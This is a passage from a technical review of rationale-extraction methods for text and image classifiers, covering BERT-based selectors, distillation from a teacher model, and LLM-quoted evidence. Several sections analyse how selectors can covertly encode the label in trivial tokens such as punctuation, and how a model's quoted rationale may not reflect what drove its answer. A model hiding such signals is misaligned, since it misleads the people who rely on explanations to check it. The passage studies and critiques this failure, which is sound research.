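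If the estimate of $\phi$ is too low, an encoding can pass the test. The image experiment allows a rough check. The reported scores imply an estimate of 0.023 nats for the marginal encoding, while the true value is about 0.216 if the animal can always be identified from the picture. Part of the gap probably arose because the networks recognised the animals poorly, since a perfect classifier would have given the optimal selection an EVAL-X score of 0 instead of −0.34. The marginal encoding still fell below the threshold at $\alpha = 20$, but with $\alpha = 10$ it would have scored −0.64 and passed.

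Overestimating $\phi$ penalises selections that do not encode the label. The optimal selection in the same experiment lost 0.04 points although its true $\phi$ is zero. At $\alpha = 20$, an error of 0.01 nats changes the score by 0.2, which is more than the EVAL-X difference between the first two selectors in the worked example. Raising $\alpha$ to catch weaker encodings also magnifies the effect of these errors on the score.

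Selection probabilities are especially hard to estimate for long texts, which allow so many masks that most will occur once or never in a dataset of reviews. The experiments avoided this problem by using a handful of features, four image patches, or the five most common selections from a template. None used natural reviews. Testing single words, such as "yellow" in the beer reviews, would need far less data but would miss a code that uses combinations of words.

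## Rationale models built on pretrained language models

Most of the rationale models described so far use small recurrent networks trained mainly on the reviews. BERT and other pretrained language models first train on a large body of general text, so they already represent the meaning of words in context when training on the reviews begins.

A stronger selector should be better at finding evidence and at encoding the label, because it can only encode a label that it can predict. The proof by Jethani and colleagues that encoding is optimal assumes networks flexible enough to learn any rule, and a stronger network comes closer to meeting this assumption.

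### RNP with BERT on beer reviews

*Towards Trustworthy Explanation* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) used BERT for both the selector and the predictor and kept 10% of each beer review. The table compares its results for RNP with those Liu and colleagues got from GRUs at about the same sparsity.

| RNP | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU: rationale F1 | 48.8 | 63.7 | 58.7 |
| BERT: rationale F1 | 20.0 | 27.6 | 22.8 |
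| GRU: accuracy (%) | 79.7 | 82.9 | 84.7 |
| BERT: accuracy (%) | 91.0 | 82.4 | 74.0 |

With BERT, F1 drops by more than half on every aspect. Words chosen at random would score between 11 and 13, so the selections are poor but not random. On appearance, the BERT model predicts the label more accurately despite its worse rationales, as it would if it were encoding the label, but on palate both its rationales and its predictions are worse.

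The experiments differ in much more than the network. Zhang and colleagues left out reviews longer than 120 tokens, so their reviews average about 90 tokens instead of about 145, and they had less than half as many to train on. They tested on 200 reviews per aspect with annotations from Bao and colleagues, while Liu and colleagues used the larger set labelled by McAuley's team. Zhang and colleagues also applied no continuity penalty, which would have discouraged scattered selections. They report averages over five runs, whereas each GRU figure comes from one.

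The appearance score is odd in another way. People marked 19.2% of the text, so a model that keeps 10% of it with a precision of 48.7% should have a recall of about 25% and an F1 of about 33. The reported recall is 11.7%, which would fit a model that kept only about 5% of the text, and the reported F1 is 20. Averaging over reviews might explain part of this mismatch.

*Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (Yuan, Hu et al., 2025) trains GRU models on the same short aroma reviews for a fairer comparison.

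| Rationale F1, aroma | RNP | Invariant rationalization | FR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, one layer | 41.8 | 44.1 | 50.2 |
| GRU, three layers | 44.9 | 45.0 | 53.7 |
| BERT | 32.0 | 33.2 | 39.5 |

RNP's score with a one-layer GRU is 22 points lower here than in the first table, so much of the original gap probably comes from the setup. Replacing the GRU with BERT lowers the score by about another ten points, and BERT does worse than the GRU with all three methods. The BERT row comes from Zhang and colleagues, although their main results list RNP at 27.6 on aroma, not 32.0. The 32.0 may come from their additional runs with a continuity penalty.

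Tuning could account for some of the remaining gap. When Zhang and colleagues cut FR's learning rate to a fifth, its F1 with BERT rose from 28.0 to 35.4 on aroma and from 22.4 to 31.8 on palate. They also trained it on reviews with an added comma or full stop that agreed with the label 80% of the time. Halving the number of training passes on these reviews raised aroma F1 from 27.0 to 39.0 but lowered accuracy from 84.5% to 78.0%. More training improved the predictions but worsened the rationales, which could be a sign of either interlocking or encoding.

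### Existing remedies with BERT

Zhang and colleagues proposed a remedy called causal rationalization (CR). During training, CR removes selected words one at a time and measures how much the predictor's probability for the true label drops. Training then favors selecting words whose removal causes a large drop.

This credit doesn't distinguish evidence from a code, because it depends on the confidence of a predictor that may have learned the code. If the predictor has learned that a full stop means positive, removing the full stop lowers its confidence just as removing "lovely" would.

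Liu and colleagues tested A2I, which trains the predictor against an attacker, by adding it to FR with BERT. They used the main settings of Zhang and colleagues and copied the first three rows below from that group's paper.

| Rationale F1 with BERT, about 10% of text | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNP | 20.0 | 27.6 | 22.8 |
| A2R | 25.9 | 29.8 | 25.4 |
| CR | 28.0 | 39.0 | 26.5 |
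| FR | 26.4 | 34.8 | 30.9 |
| FR + A2I | 33.6 | 40.5 | 33.3 |

With BERT, A2I adds 7.2, 5.7 and 2.4 points to FR. It added 6.9, 2.7 and 2.4 with GRUs, so it seems to help about as much with either encoder. FR with A2I still scores 24 to 29 points lower on BERT than on GRUs, although the differences in setup affect that comparison too. Liu and colleagues report attack success rates for the GRU models, which don't show whether the BERT predictor had learned trivial patterns.

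### Why a pretrained selector might choose badly

Yuan and colleagues blame what they call token homogeneity. In a Transformer, the type of network behind BERT, each layer adds information from all the other words to each word's vector. After twelve layers, the vectors in a review may be so similar that the selector can hardly distinguish a word like "lovely" from a comma.

They measured this by summing the variance of the word vectors across dimensions. In BERT, ELECTRA and RoBERTa, the total was much smaller in the last layer than in earlier ones. But the measure depends on the scale of the vectors. If every vector shrinks by half, the total falls to a quarter, although the words remain as easy to separate. The paper's plots of attention weights are better evidence, since they show that in the final layers the words in a text attend to much the same positions.

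Yuan and colleagues also varied the layer at which selection takes place, splitting a single twelve-layer model into a selector made of the early layers and a predictor made of the rest. On aroma, F1 was highest when the selector had seven layers. A selector with more layers did worse, as their explanation predicts, but it also left fewer layers for the predictor, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

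They also argue that BERT strengthens misleading correlations between aspects. They trained a GRU and a BERT classifier to the same F1 on appearance, then tested both on aroma and palate, where BERT did better. In their example, BERT gets all three aspects right for a review that is positive about appearance and negative about the other two. That looks more like a general ability to recognise sentiment than reliance on a correlation, which would have led BERT to label all three positive.

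Yuan and colleagues counted a rationale as meaningless if RNP classified the review correctly but the rationale missed most of the annotated text and contained many function words or punctuation marks. With BERT, 47.7% of the aroma reviews had meaningless rationales when function words and punctuation marks had to make up at least 30% of the rationale, and 12.4% did when the threshold was 50%. They report that the rate was significantly higher with BERT than with the GRU.

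The 30% threshold is too low to identify meaningless text. One review in the paper has a sentence praising the beer's smell of caramel and light hops, and nearly half of its tokens are function words or punctuation. A similar sentence about the wrong aspect would therefore count as a meaningless rationale. The 12.4% figure is more informative, though it doesn't show whether the selected tokens signalled the label.

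### Splitting one model in two

Yuan and colleagues propose PLMR as a remedy, which selects words in the middle of a pretrained model. The first seven layers of BERT form the selector, and the sixth and seventh discard words in stages. The remaining five form the predictor. During training, the predictor also classifies the full text, and an additional loss term penalises it for doing worse on the rationale than on the full text.

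| Rationale F1, about 10% of text | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short reviews: RNP with BERT | 25.2 | 32.0 | 29.7 |
| Short reviews: PLMR without the full-text terms | 55.0 | 59.5 | 47.1 |
| Short reviews: PLMR | 56.8 | 64.0 | 50.2 |
| Longer reviews: best GRU method compared | 63.9 | 66.2 | 53.1 |
| Longer reviews: PLMR | 70.0 | 69.2 | 56.6 |

Most of the improvement comes from the new selector and remains when the full-text terms are removed. PLMR also beats the best GRU methods in the comparison, so a pretrained network doesn't necessarily produce worse rationales. Making the network larger had little effect. On the appearance aspect, with about 20% of the text selected, three base-sized models scored between 87.5 and 89.1 and three large ones between 88.3 and 89.3.

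The equations don't make clear whether the finished model's predictor receives the selected words or their hidden states. For the rationale loss, its input is $M \odot X$, the selected words. For the full-text loss, its input is the hidden states computed by the selector's layers. If the finished model passes on the hidden states of the selected words, as splitting one network would suggest, those states can already contain information from the whole review. The vector for a single full stop could then contain the label, even if the selector kept the same full stop in every review. RNP's guarantee that unselected words cannot enter the prediction would no longer hold, and a high F1 wouldn't reveal the problem.

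### Learning from a larger rationale model

Dai and Goebel (2026), in *Learn from A Rationalist*, avoid this problem by masking the word vectors before the predictor's first layer. They focus on small pretrained models, which lose more accuracy than large ones when they can use only part of the input. Their method, REKD (rationale extraction with knowledge distillation), trains a small rationale model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher.

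The student minimises

$$\alpha\Big[L_{\text{task}} + \lambda_s\Big(\sum_i m_i - s\Big)^2\Big] + (1-\alpha)\Big[\lambda_R \sum_i D_{KL}\big(q_i^T \,\|\, q_i^S\big) + \tau^2 D_{KL}\big(\hat Y^T \,\|\, \hat Y^S\big)\Big].$$

The first bracket is the ordinary RNP loss, which combines the cross-entropy $L_{\text{task}}$ with a penalty for missing the target of $s$ selected words. The second trains the student to copy the teacher. The weights that the teacher and student give to keeping and dropping word $i$ are $q_i^T$ and $q_i^S$, and their predicted label probabilities are $\hat Y^T$ and $\hat Y^S$. The temperature $\tau$ falls from 5 to 0.1 during training, so the student copies soft preferences at first and nearly definite choices later.

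Dai and Goebel tested REKD on IMDB movie reviews, keeping about 10% of the tokens, and on two collections of small photographs, keeping about 15% of each image's 196 patches. One of the collections was CIFAR-100, for which they used the 20 broad classes. ViT is a Transformer for images. The figures are averages over ten runs.

| Accuracy (%) | Full input | Rationale, no teacher | Rationale, with teacher |
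|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB: BERT Base (teacher) | 91.4 | 91.2 | – |
| IMDB: BERT Small | 88.9 | 88.1 | 90.6 |
| IMDB: BERT Mini | 87.7 | 86.3 | 89.2 |
| CIFAR-10: ViT Base (teacher) | 98.4 | 96.4 | – |
| CIFAR-10: ViT Small | 98.1 | 88.9 | 96.8 |
| CIFAR-10: ViT Tiny | 96.8 | 79.7 | 93.6 |
| CIFAR-100: ViT Base (teacher) | 94.7 | 83.0 | – |
| CIFAR-100: ViT Small | 94.4 | 77.9 | 84.5 |
| CIFAR-100: ViT Tiny | 90.3 | 64.5 | 77.7 |

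The teacher clearly makes the students more accurate. On IMDB, they are more accurate with a tenth of the review than ordinary classifiers of the same size are with all of it. Dai and Goebel suggest that the teacher's rationales contain strong patterns that the small classifiers had missed. The students could also do better if the selected words encoded a good prediction, or if it helped to learn from the teacher's label probabilities, which the full-text classifiers didn't have.

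These accuracy scores can't distinguish the three explanations. Dai and Goebel don't score overlap with human highlights, because a model may have learned something that people would not mark. In their example, a model diagnoses cancer from the name of the hospital, and showing that name would be a truthful explanation and a useful warning. This is a good argument against treating human highlights as the truth, but accuracy still doesn't test for encoding.

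The paper acknowledges that models like the one it proposes can learn "covert communication channels", and argues that imitating the teacher restricts the student's ability to form them. Training penalizes the student for departing from the teacher's selections, so this works if those selections are sound. If the teacher uses a code, the same penalty trains the student to use it too.

Suppose the teacher follows the punctuation code and gives a probability of 0.99 to keeping the full stop in a positive review and 0.01 to keeping "lovely". A student with these probabilities reversed selects real evidence, and its task loss can be 0. But at a temperature of 1, ignoring the random numbers used in sampling, its selections differ from the teacher's by about 9.0 nats, and training penalises this difference. A student that copies the code has a task loss of 0 and avoids the penalty, so training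 favours the code.

One of the paper's examples is hard to interpret for this reason. A small BERT model misclassifies a movie review because of a negative remark about a television adaptation. After learning from the teacher, it selects other words and classifies the review correctly. It may have learned that the remark was not about the movie, but a selector that had already decided the review was positive and then avoided negative words would make the same correction.

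Although Dai and Goebel say that a teacher should be validated before students learn from it, their main experiments don't include such a check. The image teachers they picked were slightly more accurate than the average ViT Base run, but accuracy wouldn't reveal a code in the teachers' selections. Giving the teacher's selections to EVAL-X, the classifier trained on random selections, would be a more useful check.

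### Asking a language model to quote its evidence

A large language model can classify a review and quote the words that support its answer. Liu and colleagues tried this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small model from 2024. In one version they put two worked examples in the prompt, and in another they fine-tuned the model on the class labels, without any annotated rationales.

| Rationale F1 | Beer appearance | Beer aroma | Beer palate | Hotel location | Hotel service | Hotel cleanliness |
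|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, two examples | 15.7 | 20.6 | 16.4 | 51.6 | 48.3 | 41.1 |
| Llama, fine-tuned | 60.2 | 59.8 | 50.4 | 46.8 | 53.3 | 39.9 |
| RNP + A2I, GRU | 57.8 | 66.6 | 62.0 | 51.7 | 47.1 | 36.4 |
| FR + A2I, GRU | 57.7 | 66.9 | 62.6 | 57.3 | 47.7 | 39.4 |

The small GRU models compare well with Llama. Liu and colleagues set no length for Llama's quotations, but the fine-tuned version's precision and recall imply that it quoted roughly 10% of each beer review, close to the sparsity of the GRU models in the table.

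Given two examples, Llama had a precision of 13.0% to 17.9% on beer reviews, about what randomly selected text would score. It probably selected real opinions about the wrong aspect. In one published answer about a beer's appearance, it selected praise for the taste, the carbonation and the beer overall. Llama did better on hotel reviews, where fine-tuning helped only on the service aspect.

Liu and colleagues report no accuracy for Llama, because about half the fine-tuned model's answers on some hotel tasks contained no clear label. The comparison therefore covers only overlap with human highlights. When answers were in the wrong format, they used GPT-3.5 to extract the quotations.

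The requested format also puts the label before the quotation, so Llama reads the whole review and gives its answer before producing the words meant to support it. Unlike RNP, it has no predictor limited to the quoted words, so the quotation may have played no part in the answer. Puli and colleagues' template experiment with Llama 3 showed that such quotations can also encode the label.

### Asking legal experts

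Overlap scores measure agreement with highlights made in advance. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, instead had a legal expert judge the extracts directly. The classifier, a version of BERT trained on legal text called LEGAL-BERT, predicted whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation.

They built a new dataset because they found serious errors in the old ones. In one earlier collection, only 652 of the 3,549 training cases labelled as non-violations were actually non-violations. Many of the others were inadmissible cases, which the court had never decided on the merits. The new experiments used 1,573 cases with a violation and 1,573 without.

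The extraction methods MaRC and ISR both work on an already trained classifier, rather than training a selector and a predictor together. MaRC, by Brinner and Zarrieß, searches for a mask for each document such that the text inside it preserves the prediction and the text outside it does not support the prediction. ISR tries several ways of scoring words and several extract lengths, then keeps the extract whose removal changes the classifier's output most.

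One expert read the facts of ten cases in which the court had found a violation and highlighted the passages that supported this outcome. A second expert then judged the highlights made by the first expert, by MaRC and by ISR, asking whether each set supported a violation and whether it was enough to establish one. Four legal experts had developed the guidelines on twelve pilot cases.

Namazov and colleagues conclude that the models' reasons for predicting violations differ substantially from those of legal experts, even though the extracts had strong faithfulness scores. These scores are versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness, and both methods choose their extracts by closely related measures, so high scores are less surprising.

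The study is small, with ten cases and one expert, and all ten cases ended in a finding of a violation. The disagreement also has two possible causes. The extracts may misrepresent what LEGAL-BERT relied on, or they may correctly show that it relied on details with no legal weight. If the second explanation is right, as with Dai and Goebel's hospital name, the expert would be right to reject the reasoning even though the extract showed it accurately.
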